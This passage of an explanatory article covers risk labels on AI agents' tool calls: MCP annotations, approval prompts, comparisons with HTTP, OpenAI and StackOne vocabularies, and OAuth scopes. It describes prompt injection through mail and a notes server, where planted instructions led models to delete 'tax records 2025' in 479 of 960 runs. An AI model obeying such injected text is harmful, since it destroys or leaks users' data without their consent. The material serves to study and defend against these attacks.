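# Standard risk labels for AI agents' tool calls

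## What is a tool call, and why label its risk?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program offers, such as searching a database, making a payment or deleting a file. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a named function with given arguments. Agent developers often use tools written by strangers, so they may know little about what a given call will do. A risk label is a machine-readable statement about what a tool can do, for instance that it only reads data or that it can destroy data.

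Much of the debate about such labels concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which applications find and call tools supplied by others. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at the AI company Anthropic, which released it as open source in November 2024. They built it because every new data source needed its own custom connection to every AI system, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The first version had no risk labels. The revision of March 26, 2025, added them as "annotations", which are optional hints on whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether a repeated call is safe and whether it reaches the outside world, according to the project's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

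MCP has since become very common. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of people involved, since automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has housed the project since December 2025, provides a measure closer to actual use. Its *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August as in January, but does not give the absolute number.

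### The path of a call

Two programs take part. The host is the application the user works in; it runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. The server is the program that offers tools and runs them when a call arrives. In the architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code, connected to one server that runs remotely at the error-tracking company Sentry and to another that runs on the user's own machine and handles files. (The specification also has a "client", the connector inside the host that holds the link to one server. For risk labels the two act as one.)

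Suppose an MCP server for mail has three tools: `read_mail`, `send_mail` and `delete_mail`. A user types "Delete last week's newsletter" into the host.

Before the model can do anything about this, the host has to know which tools exist. It sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns a tool definition for each of the three. A shortened definition of the last might look like this:

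```json
{
  "name": "delete_mail",
  "description": "Permanently delete one message",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "message_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["message_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The model uses the name, description and input format to choose the tool and fill in its arguments. The `annotations` line is the risk label, and the server's author can leave it out.

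The host merges these definitions with those from any other servers the user has connected and gives the model the combined list. The model first picks `read_mail` to find the newsletter. The server fetches the messages, and the host passes their text to the model, which then generates a request to call `delete_mail` with the identifier of one message. The mailbox is still unchanged because the host has not yet sent that request to the server.

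At this point the host may show an approval prompt, which blocks the call until the user answers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation, weaker than "MUST". If the user agrees, or if the host does not ask, the host sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the message identifier. The server tries to delete the message and returns a confirmation or an error, which the host passes back to the model. The model then answers the user or asks for another call.

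A person can also step in after the server receives a call. The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a server reply to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host then asks the user and resends the call with the answer. This works only on hosts that relay such questions. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, supports them in general release (Anthropic, *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, 2026), but many other hosts do not. A server also cannot detect whether the host has already asked the user on its own.

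### When the instruction comes from the mail

Approval prompts matter partly because agents don't always do what their users want. Models misread tasks, and they are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the content it reads as if the user had written it. A language model receives its instructions and that content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so anyone who can email the user can try to give the agent instructions.

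In the mail example, the result of `read_mail` might contain an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address and then delete the message. If the model complies, it will make ordinary, well-formed calls to `send_mail` and `delete_mail`, and there will be no grounds for the server to refuse them.

Attackers already send such mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. According to Microsoft, its Defender product caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts by email in four weeks (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft*). We can't tell from this count how many attempts got past the filter, or how many of those a model obeyed.

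Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the second of those questions with an experiment in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They built a small server that held notes and asked agents to list the notes and delete one titled "old draft". The list came back with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. They ran five inexpensive models through four software kits for building agents, none of which asks for approval by default. One model never deleted the tax records. The other four deleted them in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 of 240 runs for one model to 215 of 240 for another. This spread suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model, and stronger models may well resist more often.

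### What a host can do without labels

Under the specification, hosts should also ask the user to confirm "sensitive operations", which requires them to tell sensitive operations from harmless ones. If the three mail tools carry no labels, the host can only ask about every call, ask about none, or guess.

Under a strict reading of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, hosts would ask the user about every tool call, because its general principles include explicit user consent before any tool runs. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out an inbox, and the agent reads 40 messages, deletes six and sends two replies. The user gets 48 approval prompts, 40 of them about reading mail that the user has just told the agent to read. After clicking "allow" that many times, the user is unlikely to read a deletion prompt carefully. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write in a blog post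 on annotations that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and to rely on isolating the agent instead.

Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source hosts and agent-building kits in their source code and found no approval step in 32 of them. The kits lack one partly because their makers expect whoever builds the finished application to add it. If nobody does, an agent can carry out injected deletions like those described above.

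That leaves guessing from names, which is easy for `delete_mail` but hard for `tidy_inbox` or `apply_rules`, either of which might delete hundreds of messages. The same researchers tried it because they needed to pick out destructive tools from a thousand code repositories. Their rules searched for verbs such as "delete", "drop", "send" and "transfer", skipped names that began with "get" or "list", and also used descriptions, existing labels and any confirmation code. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers then listed in full, the rules flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools they had extracted, or 29 percent. The rules also flagged tools that were not destructive, which accounted for 97 of the 366 flagged tools that the team checked individually. The researchers used these rules to draw a research sample, and a company building a product for the task would presumably do better.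 A host can also have a language model guess, as the coding agent Qwen Code does by default. But a tool's name, description and arguments may not contain the answer, and in that case a better guessing method would not help the host.

A label moves the judgment to the tool's developer, who is best placed to make it because they know what the code does. If `read_mail` is labeled read-only and the host has reason to believe the label, the inbox job needs eight prompts instead of 48, and each of the eight concerns something the user might want to stop. Establishing whether the host should believe the label is harder. Hosts "MUST" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, while the rule on human approval is not a "MUST".

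Labels are easy to confuse with permissions and sandboxes, which are also safeguards. A label describes what a tool call may do, but the call still runs if no host acts on the label. A permission is a grant of access that a system enforces. For example, if a user allows an agent only to read mail, the mail provider will reject the agent's attempt to delete a message. A sandbox blocks the code running inside it from reaching any file or network address that the sandbox's operator has not allowed.

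In some runs of the notes experiment, the server's only safeguard was an annotation marking the delete tool as destructive. All 180 deletions that the models attempted in those runs went through, because the software between model and server did not act on the annotation. The MCP maintainers likewise say that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or a sandbox rather than rely on annotations. Labels can still help where permissions don't separate mistaken actions from intended ones. A user who occasionally wants the agent to delete mail must give it permission to do so, and the mail provider will then carry out a mistaken deletion as readily as an intended one. A label lets the host identify deletion calls and pause before running them.

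### Many hosts, many servers

A host's makers and a mail server's author could agree on a private risk label without a standard. MCP allows this because a tool definition can carry extra fields under a name its author controls, such as `com.example/risk`. But as the maintainers point out in the same blog post, a host will not act on a field its makers don't know about. The mail server's author would have to reach the same agreement with the makers of every other host.

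Many different hosts may call a popular server. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, the analytics company's live tally of the software calling its own server, lists more than a dozen kinds in a single week. Claude Code makes 32 percent of the calls and the code editor Cursor 10 percent, with a long tail below one percent. Hosts can also connect to servers from almost anyone. A registry is a public list in which anyone may publish a server, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened an official one in preview in September 2025. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry's operators check that a publisher owns the web domain or GitHub account in the server's name, but leave code scanning to others. A directory is narrower, listing only tools that a platform has reviewed before offering them to its users. The registry's operators expect downstream marketplaces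 to do that kind of curation.

With M hosts and N servers, private arrangements need up to M × N agreements, one for each pair. A common vocabulary needs M + N implementations, because each host's makers write the code that reads the labels once and each server's author applies them once. For four hosts and six servers, that is 24 agreements against 10 implementations. The author of a seventh server would need four new agreements under private arrangements, but with a common vocabulary would only have to label the server's tools. The saving, M × N − (M + N), is zero for two hosts and two servers and negative for a single host, so a company that runs one host and all its servers gains nothing from a public standard. The saving grows quickly as more hosts and servers are added. Yao and colleagues counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry and studied 41 hosts and kits, which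 together make about 1.2 million possible pairs and 29,283 implementations.

The 1.2 million is an upper bound, since most of those pairs will never be used together. The comparison also treats an agreement and an implementation as equal amounts of work, but they may differ. Two engineers can settle a private field in an afternoon, while a public vocabulary has to suit mail, databases and payments, and is hard to change once thousands of authors have used it. The total is M + N only if servers provide the labels and hosts use them. Labels don't help a host that ignores them, and without them even the most carefully designed host has to ask for approval, allow the call or guess its risk.

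## What exactly do MCP's four standard labels mean?

MCP's annotations include four yes-or-no fields about risk and a fifth field, `title`, which is just a display name. The schema, a file that fixes the format of every MCP message, gives each risk field a short definition and a default, the value a host should assume when the tool's author leaves the field out. The table follows the wording in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a Python version of the schema. The last column gives one example of what a host could do with each field, taken from the Model Context Protocol maintainers' blog post on annotations.

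| Field | If true | If false | Default | Possible use when true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool makes only additive updates | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating a call may have a further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
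| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool works in a closed domain | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, while turning it up by one degree is not. The schema's examples for `openWorldHint` are a web search tool, whose world is open, and a memory tool, whose world is closed.

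Each label defaults to the more worrying of its two values. A host that follows the schema treats an unlabeled tool as one that may change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and may reach the outside world. The host's code has to apply these defaults, because MCP's Python kit leaves an absent field as `None`. In Python, a test such as `if destructive_hint` treats `None` as false, so a host that relies on it will treat every tool without a `destructiveHint` as harmless, which is the opposite of the default.

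The `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` fields are "meaningful only when `readOnlyHint == false`". A tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything, and calling it again still changes nothing. The condition does not apply to `openWorldHint`, because a read-only tool can still return text written by a stranger.

These definitions are current. The latest revision, released July 28, 2026, rebuilt much of the protocol, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to annotations. The Python kit's documentation from after that release, Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, has the same wording and defaults. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027, as the target date for the next revision. In late November, the project's draft list of changes for that revision had only two small entries, neither about annotations.

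### From 81 forms to 10 meanings

Each of the four fields can be true, false or absent, so a tool's annotations can have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found 66 of them in use on public servers. Many of these combinations mean the same thing.

An absent field means the same as its default, so each field has only two possible meanings, and the 81 forms reduce to 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In eight of these, the tool is read-only. The destructive and idempotent fields have no meaning for read-only tools, so these eight differ only in `openWorldHint` and reduce to two. The eight combinations for tools that are not read-only all have different meanings, so there are 2 + 8 = 10 meanings in total.

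| Read-only? | Destructive? | Idempotent? | Open world? | Forms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | No | 9 | Look up a note in the agent's own memory |
| Yes | – | – | Yes | 18 | Search the web |
| No | No | Yes | No | 2 | Create a local folder unless it already exists |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Subscribe an address to a public newsletter |
| No | No | No | No | 4 | Add a line to a local notebook |
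| No | No | No | Yes | 8 | Post a comment on a public website |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | Delete the local record with a given identifier |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | Replace the text of a public web page |
| No | Yes | No | No | 8 | Delete the oldest local record |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 16 | Run any command on a computer with internet access |

The last row includes both the tool with no annotations and the shortened `delete_mail` definition from the mail example, which set `readOnlyHint` to false and `destructiveHint` to true. Both values are defaults, so under the schema that label means the same as an empty one. A host's makers might still give it more weight, but it is weak evidence that somebody thought about the question, since a template may have filled in the values.

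An author adds information to the defaults only by setting `readOnlyHint` to true, `destructiveHint` to false, `idempotentHint` to true or `openWorldHint` to false. Each of these values describes a tool as safer than the default does, so if a host applies the defaults properly, a label can only lower its estimate of the tool's risk. If an author omits a true label from a safe tool, the user gets some unnecessary prompts, but a false label on a dangerous tool may remove a prompt that the user needed.

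### Labeling the three mail tools

Full labels for the mail server might look like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | true | no meaning | no meaning | true |
| `send_mail` | false | false | false | true |
| `delete_mail` | false | true | true | false |

`read_mail` is read-only because it fetches messages without changing the mailbox. The better value for its `openWorldHint` is true, even though the tool contacts only one mailbox. The maintainers explain that this hint is partly about what a tool's output "might carry back", and strangers write much of the mail, which can contain a prompt injection.

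`send_mail` is not read-only, because it puts a new message in the recipient's inbox. It removes nothing, so under the schema it is additive rather than destructive. It is not idempotent, because calling it twice with the same text sends two copies. It is open-world, because the recipient can be anyone.

`delete_mail` is destructive because it removes a message permanently. It is also idempotent, because a second call with the same message identifier does not change the mailbox again, though the server may return an error. Its domain is closed because it acts only inside the user's own mailbox. The documentation of Nuxt, a framework for building websites, gives the same four values to an example tool that deletes user accounts.

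`idempotentHint` doesn't indicate whether the first call is safe. If an agent deletes the wrong message, the first call does all the damage, even if repeating it is harmless. The correct value also depends on how the tool identifies its target. A tool that deleted the newest message in the inbox, without taking a message identifier, would not be idempotent, because each identical call would delete another message.

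### Cases the definitions do not settle

The schema's test for `readOnlyHint` is whether a tool modifies "its environment", but the schema does not define that term. Suppose a tool searches a company's customer records, and the server writes each search to an access log. If the environment includes the server's own disk, the tool isn't read-only. The documentation for MCP's C# kit supports this strict reading. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, read-only tools have no side effects beyond using computing resources, and they "don't create, update, or delete data in any system".

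Remote servers commonly log requests, so few remote tools would pass that test, and the label would spare users very few prompts. It is more useful to ignore logs and ask whether anything changes that the user or another person would care about. But authors will draw that line in different places. `read_mail` might mark each message as read, and the user might then overlook one. Opening a shared document might show its owner that the user has looked at it. The exemption for computing resources is also generous, since a read-only query on a large database can result in a substantial bill.

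Sending a message is harder to classify under `destructiveHint`. It is additive, but the sender usually can't take it back, and many users would rather have an agent delete a newsletter than send the wrong email to a client. Some people therefore use "destructive" more broadly. The software vendor HasMCP includes "significant, irreversible side effects" in its explanation of the field, which would make `send_mail` destructive. Payments are also hard to classify. A payment adds an entry to two accounts and deletes nothing, so a developer can set `destructiveHint` to false for a payment tool without violating the schema.

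This can change which calls the user is asked about. In the earlier inbox job, a host that asked only about destructive calls would show six prompts instead of eight, and the agent would send both replies without a prompt.

Moving a message to the trash fits neither description. The message leaves the inbox, so the update is not "only additive", and a strict tool author would set `destructiveHint` to true. Yet the user can restore the message with a click until the mail provider empties the trash. Setting the label to true may make the host interrupt the user over something easy to reverse, but setting it to false gives the host no warning that the message may be permanently deleted in a month. Ordinary edits have the same problem. Moving a meeting to another day replaces the old date, which the user can recover only if the calendar keeps a history.

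The meaning of "open world" depends on where the server runs. The maintainers note that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network, or anything beyond the local machine. A security team might call the domain of a tool that searches the company's internal wiki closed, since only people inside the company can reach it. But the C# documentation describes an open world as an "unpredictable or dynamic set of entities", which also fits a wiki that thousands of employees and contractors can edit. If the wiki also displays support tickets, customers can put text in front of the agent, much as strangers can through web search. A wiki server's developer sets the label before any company installs the server, and so can't know which of these situations will apply.

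`openWorldHint` also combines two different risks. `read_mail` brings in text from outsiders and `send_mail` lets data out to them, but both have the same value. Some of the proposed new fields would separate the two risks.

Authors had little official guidance on such cases until recently. MCP's maintainers publish an example server called Everything, and for a long time only one of its 18 tools had annotations. The contributor olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, proposed labeling all 18 to make the server a complete reference, and the maintainers accepted the change in May 2026. An example server can show how to label clear cases, but the schema still has no rule for logs, trash folders or payments. An author in doubt can leave a field out and let the default apply, though this causes an extra prompt.

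### Calls that succeed and tasks that fail

Even a clear and truthful label describes only one call at a time. Trofimov and Novikov study tasks that go wrong even though each tool works as intended, and compare the safeguards such tasks need with the information MCP's annotations can carry.

Their "effect-history" model separates what happened in the outside world from the host's information about it. (Their term for the software that issues the calls, which in MCP is the host, is "runtime".) A payment either went through or did not, but the host's record of the attempt can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". A task made up of several calls ends when the host either declares it complete, which implies that certain effects took place, or cancels it. The host can neutralize an earlier effect with a compensating action such as a refund. An effect "survives" if it happened and nothing has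 neutralized it.

An execution is safe if the surviving effects match how the task ended. A completed purchase should leave exactly one payment, and a cancelled purchase should leave none.

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways this can fail, which they call anomalies. In A1 to A3, the host does not know whether a call took effect and acts anyway. A4 to A6 arise from the structure of a single task, and A7 and A8 from contact with other agents or people. For each anomaly, the table shows what is needed to rule it out and whether they judge that MCP's annotations can express that.

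| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would rule it out | In the annotations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Duplicated effect | The agent pays one invoice twice | A way to recognize repeats of the same action | Limited: only a hint that repeating is safe |
| A2 Missing effect | The host declares an order complete, but the payment never happened | A reliable answer on whether the effect occurred; a joint commitment where several tools take part | No |
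| A3 Orphaned compensation | The host issues a refund without knowing whether there was a payment | A reliable answer before the host compensates | No |
| A4 Residue | A cancelled trip leaves a ticket nobody can refund | Preventing the leftover effect, or a dependable way to neutralize it | No |
| A5 Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, and the approval never comes | A preview of the effect, or a provisional hold | No |
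| A6 Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose booking the host then cancels | A record of which effects depend on which, and control over when they become final | No |
| A7 Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates to one document | Coordination over the shared document | No: only whether the tool reaches outside |
| A8 Phantom consequence | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see an effect, and when | No |

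### The invoice paid twice

Suppose a host calls `pay_invoice`, the server makes the payment, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The host records the outcome as "unknown" because it can't tell whether the server paid or crashed before paying.

If the host calls the tool again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the first call succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may receive money it never spent. If it abandons the task without requesting one, it may leave an unwanted payment in place. Waiting avoids these errors but leaves the task unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no procedure on the host's side can both rule out these errors and finish the task unless the tool provides some way to establish what happened.

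Earlier versions of MCP could resume a broken response stream and redeliver missed messages, but the July 2026 revision removed that mechanism. A broken stream now loses the request, and the host must send it again as a new request with a new identifier, according to Model Context Protocol. The server therefore can't tell from the identifier that the second request repeats the first.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key. The caller attaches a unique code to each intended action and reuses the code for every retry. A server that recognizes the code returns the original result without repeating the action.

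`idempotentHint` describes a tool and doesn't include an idempotency key to identify repeated requests. For example, a payment tool might take only a payee and an amount. A company might owe the same supplier the same sum twice, so the server can't assume that two identical calls are one payment. The accurate value is therefore false, which warns the host against retrying but gives it no safe alternative.

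Now suppose the author adds an argument called `payment_key`. Two calls with identical arguments, including the key, lead to a single payment, so the author can truthfully set `idempotentHint` to true. But no annotation identifies the key or indicates that a retry must reuse its value. If the first call fails, the model may generate a new key when it retries. The server then pays the invoice a second time, even though the label was correct.

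The author can explain the key in the tool's description, and a capable model may well follow the explanation correctly. But simple retry code in the host runs without the model, so it cannot rely on that explanation. Trofimov and Novikov note more generally that a tool can specify such an arrangement in its input format or description, but hosts then have to support each tool's arrangement separately.

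The hint is more useful when the arguments themselves identify the action. If the server refuses to pay the same invoice number twice, the number serves as a key, and a host that relies on the label can safely retry. The same applies to `delete_mail` because it takes a message identifier. Even then, the hint covers only the effect of the second call, not the reply. If a repeated `delete_mail` returns "message not found", the reply shows that the message is gone but not whether the host's first call removed it. For a payment, whether the first call succeeded can matter, because the host should request a refund only for money it spent.

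MCP partly addresses this problem outside the annotations. The November 2025 revision introduced experimental "tasks", in which the server responds to a long-running request with a durable reference that the host can use to ask for the result later, even if the connection breaks. But the reference itself can get lost on the way, which Trofimov and Novikov describe as moving the unknown outcome one request earlier. Tasks are now an optional extension, and the redesigned version no longer has the request that listed existing tasks, so a host that never received the reference can't look it up that way.

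### The flight nobody could refund

In Trofimov and Novikov's other main example, an agent has to book a trip for at most €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is €1,600, so the host cancels the trip. The hotel accepts the cancellation, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses the €900.

The four labels would not have helped here. Booking a flight and booking a hotel both change things, add a reservation without deleting anything, have a further effect if repeated, and reach an outside company. `book_flight` and `book_hotel` would therefore carry identical labels, although the agent can undo only the hotel booking. With that information, the host could have booked the hotel first and bought the flight only if the total fit the budget.

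A read-only price quote from each company would have been better still, because the host could have added €900 and €700 and stopped before buying. A provisional hold that expires by itself would also have worked. A server's author can offer a quote as a separate tool and label it read-only, but the annotations have no field to link `quote_flight` to `book_flight` or indicate that the quote should come first.

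Servers can deal with part of this by asking the user for confirmation during a call. In the Model Context Protocol announcement of the July 2026 revision, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase describes plans to confirm a new project's cost this way before creating it. An airline's server could likewise show the fare and refund terms and wait for an answer. It would have no information about the hotel, so the host or the user would still have to compare the total with the budget.

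Some tasks allow no preview. An agent negotiating a price can learn the other side's reaction only by making a real offer, so the best the host can do is have a way to withdraw it.

### How much more could a label express?

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the annotations do not fully express any of the eight capabilities. They base this on comparing definitions, without calling any tools, and leave formal proofs to later work. They also hold the labels to a demanding standard. MCP's maintainers write that the read-only, destructive and idempotent hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. A label can be good enough for that decision but useless for recovering from a broken connection.

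Additional fields could close some of the gap. An annotation could name the argument that serves as an idempotency key, the tool that reports whether a payment went through, or the tool that cancels a booking. These fields would be simple, but each would help only if the server provided the function behind it.

Labels on individual tools can't prevent some other anomalies. Whether two actions conflict depends on both of them. Two agents can each add 10 to the same counter in either order with the same result, but if they overwrite the same paragraph, the result depends on who writes last. The rule for which actions conflict therefore has to belong to the document or counter that the agents share. A label also can't undo what a supplier has already done in response to a withdrawn offer. When a task needs several companies to take irreversible actions at once, the companies' own systems have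 to take part in a joint commitment. Otherwise, a crash between two calls can leave the task half done.

Developers of agent software already supply some of the missing information privately. Trofimov and Novikov reviewed six recent systems, several of which rely on details that developers attach to individual tools, such as idempotency keys or registered ways of reversing an action. None of the six covers all eight anomalies. The details also stay within each system, so another host using the same payment tool starts with only the four hints.

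## How do other platforms classify tool calls, and how do labels differ from permissions?

MCP's annotations are one of several sets of labels that describe what a call may do. The oldest set in wide use comes from HTTP, the protocol behind websites and most web services. Others come from OpenAI and from companies that sell connections between agents and business software. Their categories don't match MCP's, so a program that converts labels from one set to another has to drop some information or guess.

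### HTTP methods as labels

Every HTTP request uses a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove a record. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list, shows whether each method is "safe" and whether it is idempotent. GET is both. PUT, which stores a record at a given address, and DELETE are idempotent but not safe, while POST and PATCH are neither.

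An HTTP method is safe if the caller does not ask for any change by using it. This is close to `readOnlyHint`, but it depends on what the caller requests rather than on everything the server does. A search is still safe if the server records it in an access log, because the caller didn't ask for the log entry. MCP's schema doesn't specify whether a tool that does this counts as read-only. Web software such as search engine crawlers has long relied on the distinction between safe and unsafe methods. However, HTTP has no counterpart to `destructiveHint`. PUT may create a record or overwrite one, and the registry gives it the same values as DELETE for "safe" and "idempotent".

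These meanings reach agents through OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web service. An OpenAPI description lists each operation under its HTTP method, so software that turns the description into tools can derive a first label from the method. The label's accuracy depends on how the service uses those methods. Many services use POST for searches because a long query doesn't fit well in a web address, so a label based on the method would mark those searches as changes. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, defines a method for this case. QUERY carries content as POST does but is explicitly safe and idempotent. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as a numbered standard, RFC 10008.

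### OpenAI's two vocabularies

Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose, can call outside services through "actions". The developer describes these in OpenAPI and can add a field named `x-openai-isConsequential` to any operation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* lists the field's effects. If the field is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every call and doesn't offer an "always allow" button. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the button. If the developer leaves the field out, ChatGPT treats it as false for GET operations and true for all others, so a search that used the new QUERY method would count as consequential.

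OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. The developer of an MCP tool has to decide whether a payment is "destructive", which the schema doesn't settle, while the developer of an OpenAI action only has to decide whether the user should confirm every payment. But the OpenAI flag determines how the host behaves without recording why. A payment, a deletion and a public post all get the same value, so a host can't use the flag to treat them differently.

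The flag's value can also reflect how the developer feels about confirmation prompts. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one developer reports that setting the flag to false on a POST request worked, and another calls it a "game changer". The blog post *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* instead gives a few lines of configuration that set the flag to true on every POST operation, including searches.

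Kiota, a Microsoft code generator, also supports the flag, according to its *OpenAPI Extensions* documentation. But OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, and the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026. Custom actions do not transfer automatically to the replacement plugins, according to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*.

ChatGPT's newer apps run on MCP and use its annotations. OpenAI's *Reference* for app developers requires `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on each tool and leaves `idempotentHint` optional, although its sample tool sets only `readOnlyHint`. OpenAI uses MCP's field names but has written its own definitions. For example, a tool is open-world if it "publishes content or reaches outside the current user's account".

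Under that definition, `read_mail` should be labeled false because it stays inside the user's mailbox. True fits better under the MCP maintainers' explanation, because the mail it returns may contain text from strangers. An author who labels the tool for ChatGPT therefore gives every other host a value that could turn off a check for prompt injection. An author could honestly choose either value, so checking the label more carefully would not remove the conflict.

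OpenAI also puts an "Elevated risk" label on some product settings, such as network access for its coding agent Codex. The label is for people deciding whether to turn a feature on, and OpenAI doesn't attach it to tool calls.

### Five effects, and a protocol without labels

StackOne sells ready-made connectors that let agents use business software. Each action in its catalog declares one or more of five effects: read, write, delete, search and execute. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes how the company's software derives annotations from these effects, so nobody has to set them by hand. The software marks a tool read-only if all its effects are read or search, and destructive if any is delete. It always sets `openWorldHint` to true because every action calls an outside company's service. It never infers `idempotentHint`, because StackOne considers the HTTP method a poor guide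 once an action takes several steps.

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for agents that hand work to one another. In version 0.3 of its specification, from July 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its skills, each with a name, description, tags, examples, data formats and security requirements. The card has no field for marking a skill as read-only or destructive. A developer could tag a skill "read-only", but the specification gives tags no fixed meanings. A skill may also be too broad for such a label, since "plan a trip" can involve anything from a web search to a purchase, depending on how the receiving agent carries it out.

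The table maps each vocabulary to the four annotations. A dash means that the vocabulary has no equivalent.

| Vocabulary and value | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP: GET, QUERY | true | no meaning | no meaning | – |
| HTTP: PUT, DELETE | false | – | true | – |
| HTTP: POST, PATCH | false | – | false | – |
| OpenAI actions: consequential | usually false | – | – | – |
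| OpenAI actions: not consequential | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI apps: MCP's fields, redefined | Also rules out sending data outside ChatGPT | May delete or overwrite user data | Same as MCP | Publishes, or reaches outside the user's account |
| StackOne: read, search | true | no meaning | set by hand | true |
| StackOne: write, execute | false | false | set by hand | true |
| StackOne: delete | false | true | set by hand | true |
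| A2A: no risk label | – | – | – | – |

A converter can sensibly set `destructiveHint` to true for DELETE because the method removes a resource, but it would have to inspect each PUT operation. "Not consequential" doesn't map to any hint, because a developer may set it on either a search or a harmless write.

### "Execute", translated and translated back

StackOne's rules show how a translation can lose information. An action can declare one or more of five effects, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible declarations. Three (read, search, or both) become read-only, and the 16 that include delete become destructive. The other 12, including write alone and execute alone, become neither.

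StackOne's example of an execute action is `run_query`. Because execute is not read, search or delete, translating the label into MCP's hints sets both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` to false. In MCP's schema, that combination describes a tool that makes only additive updates, although the execute label doesn't specify what the action might do. If `run_query` accepts any database command, an agent could use it to delete a table, and a host that warns only about destructive calls would give no warning.

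Suppose another company's host also sorts tools into the five effects and receives these annotations. It can't determine which of the 12 declarations they came from. If it classifies `run_query` as "write", the tool gets the same approval policy as `create_ticket`, StackOne's example of a write.

Leaving `destructiveHint` out for execute actions would be safer, because the default is true. Execute actions would then be labeled the same as delete actions, which would cause some unnecessary prompts but hide no danger. StackOne also lets developers override the computed values on individual actions. It could preserve the original category by sending "execute" in a private field of the tool definition, though only hosts built to read that field would use it.

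### Scopes and step-by-step consent

None of these labels stops a call. To block calls, MCP relies on OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens where a user lets one application use their account with another. The user approves a list of scopes, which are short names for limited kinds of access, such as `mail:read`. An authorization server, often run by the company that holds the account, records the approval and gives the host an access token. The host attaches the token to each request, and the MCP server must check it before acting.

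Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this system optional and applies it to servers that hosts reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates with the host directly should get its credentials from its environment. Scopes may therefore never apply to an agent that deletes local files through such a server, and only the operating system's permissions or a sandbox will limit it.

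When a user connects a server, neither the user nor the host may know which scopes the agent will need. Asking for all of them would give the agent more access than most tasks require. The November 2025 revision introduced step-by-step consent through SEP-835, a Specification Enhancement Proposal (the formal route for changing MCP). For the mail server it could work like this:

1. The user connects the server and approves `mail:read`.
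2. The agent calls `delete_mail`. The server refuses, returning the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the missing scope, `mail:delete`.
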